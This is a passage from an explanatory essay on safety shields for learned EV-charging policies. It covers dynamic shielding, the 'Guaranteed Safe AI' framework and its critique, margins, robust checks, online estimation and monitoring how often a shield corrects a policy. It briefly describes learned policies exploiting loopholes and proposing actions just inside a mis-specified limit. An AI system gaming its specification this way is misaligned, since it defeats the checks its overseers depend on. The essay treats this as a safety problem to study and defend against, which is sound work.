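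Grid limits look like a good basis for a shield because engineers write them in physical units and revise them slowly. IEEE 1547 first appeared in 2003, and its next full edition came in 2018. The EU adopted its generator code in 2016 and published a draft replacement only in 2026.

Learned policies can change much faster. Training TC-CPL took an average of 16 hours for the single transformer and 23 hours for the 600-port district, so an operator could install a new policy every day. Under current government policies, the number of electric cars worldwide will also grow more than sixfold by 2035. A safety case based on how one learned policy behaved last year will soon be out of date, but a limit that doesn't depend on the policy will still apply.

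The limit a charger must obey at a given moment varies much more than the standard behind it. In the single-transformer simulation, demand-response events cut the 42 kW limit to between 20.4 and 38 kW. Operating envelopes can change every 15 minutes. Some transmission operators use dynamic line rating, which lets a line carry more power in cold weather because the air cools it better. Limits can also differ between neighbouring countries, as Spain's voltage ceiling did.

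The limits also aren't equally well specified. Reserve rules define the response to a frequency deviation down to the second, but the European draft doesn't resolve conflicts between that response and local voltage for small V2G chargers. EN 50160 doesn't divide responsibility among the fleets on a street.

Revising rules slowly can also leave a loophole open for years. Inc-dec gaming became noticeable in Great Britain after 2005, and Bloomberg was still reporting a version of it in 2024. An operator that retrains its policy every night may find such a loophole in weeks, long before a regulator can close it.

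### Shields for limits that change

An ordinary shield covers one fixed specification, so a new limit requires computing a new shield. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method for cases where the designer can list every requirement that might apply. Before operation, a program builds a separate shield for each requirement, so ten possible requirements need only ten shields, even though they could occur in more than a thousand combinations.

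When a combination comes into force, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. This can leave no action at all, for example when one shield requires at least 30 kW of charging to meet a deadline and another permits at most 20 kW. The program removes these dead ends by the same repeated deletion that builds an ordinary shield.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that discovered obstacles as they moved, and the robots never hit one. Preparing the shields took a few minutes. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than rebuilding them from scratch. That would be fast enough for charging schedules, but the team did not test the method on a grid.

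A new limit can also arrive too late to be met. The ten cars that need 220 kWh by 07:00 can start charging as late as 02:00 if 44 kW is guaranteed. If the limit could fall to 30 kW without warning and stay there, they must start by 23:40. With an hour's notice of any reduction, they could start as late as 00:08. In robot navigation, Corsi and colleagues solve this problem by treating everything the robot can't yet observe as unsafe, and by keeping the old shield until the robot is in a state that the new one covers. A charging operator that did the same would have to plan for the lowest limit on its list.

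Dynamic shields handle limits that change, but they don't correct a wrong cable record, because every shield in the set uses the same model of the system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes bounding far more general AI systems in a similar way, by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that, under the world model, the system meets the specification. A voltage shield has the same parts on a small scale. Its world model is the cable equation, its specification is the 0.95 limit, and its verifier is the program that works out the permitted power.

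Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such a proof applies to the model, not the world. He argues that for the most serious threats, nobody has a detailed enough model or the measurements to go with it. Supporters can reply that a world model may include its own uncertainty, so the proof covers a range of possible worlds.

The wrong cable is a small example of Dickson's objection. The proof that 80 kW is safe contains no mistake, but it relies on an incorrect record of the cable, so a more powerful prover would reach the same answer.

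Grids are nevertheless a much easier case than general AI systems. Voltage and current have units, agreed limits and equations that engineers have tested for more than a century. A charging controller sets a few quantities within known ranges, and an engineer can measure the cable again. A general AI system can write text and programs for almost any purpose, and no instrument or agreed threshold exists for harms such as deception. Success in bounding a charging fleet would therefore be weak evidence that the same approach can bound a general AI system, while difficulties with a single street cable are stronger evidence that it would struggle.

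### Margins, estimates and second simulators

The simplest protection against model error is a margin. If the cable's resistance could be up to 20% above its recorded value, the ten cars should draw no more than 67 kW, or 53 kW if it could be 50% higher. Margins reduce the energy cars receive even when the records are correct. In shorter training runs on the single transformer, TC-CPL policies without the 5% margin delivered about 4% more energy, with no clear change in overload.

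A robust check tests each action against a set of possible models. Suppose the resistance is between 0.08 and 0.12 ohms. For charging, the worst case is 0.12. But if the houses have already pulled the voltage down to 0.94 p.u. and the cars must discharge to raise it, the worst case is 0.08, because each kilowatt then raises the voltage least. The cars would need to supply 20 kW rather than the 16 kW calculated from the recorded 0.10 ohms. A check with a margin in only one direction would get one of these cases wrong.

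Robust methods protect only against errors that the designer thought to include. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the guarantees of robust control in general cover only uncertainties that fit the required mathematical form. A range of resistances fits easily, but a car on the wrong phase or a street supplied from its other end is harder to fit because it changes the equations themselves.

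Designers can also vary the simulator during training so that the policy has to cope with many possible grids. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes this technique, called domain randomisation, for particle accelerators. The survey also notes that a real machine drifts with temperature and wear while its simulator stays the same. A street changes similarly as residents buy heat pumps and solar panels.

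Online estimation deals with drift by updating the model from measurements. If the cars increase their charging by 40 kW and the voltage falls by 0.03 p.u., the resistance must be

0.03 × 160,000/40,000 = 0.12 ohms,

and the operator has found the error. But the neighbours don't hold still for the test. If they reduce their own load by 8 kW at the same moment, the voltage falls by only 0.024 p.u. The estimate comes out at 0.096 ohms, and the check would then approve 83 kW, more than before. The operator needs repeated measurements, preferably with small changes in charging at random times. Ikemoto (2025), in *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters*, applies the idea to the policy itself by training several policies for different conditions and shifting between them as observations arrive.

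An operator can also test a policy in a simulator that was not used to train it. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) did this for a virtual power plant, a group of small energy devices under common control. The researchers trained the policies on a model with a single connection point, then froze them and tested them in OpenDSS, a detailed simulator of local grids. The methods' ranking in the fast training simulator did not fully predict their ranking in OpenDSS.

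Testing a learned policy in a second simulator is most useful when a simple charging rule is tested alongside it. If both perform slightly worse in the second simulator, the likely cause is ordinary model error. If only the learned policy performs much worse, it may have been relying on a quirk of the first simulator. This test can't replace measurements on the street, because it won't reveal errors in cable records that both simulators use.

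An operator can also monitor how often the shield corrects the policy. A sudden increase may mean that the grid, the fleet or the policy has changed. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a policy trained to propose exactly 80 kW never triggers a shield that uses the wrong resistance, even when the voltage is at 0.94 p.u. The operator should therefore also record how often proposals fall just inside the limit, and compare predicted voltages with measured ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends logging the real measures of success separately from the reward during training.
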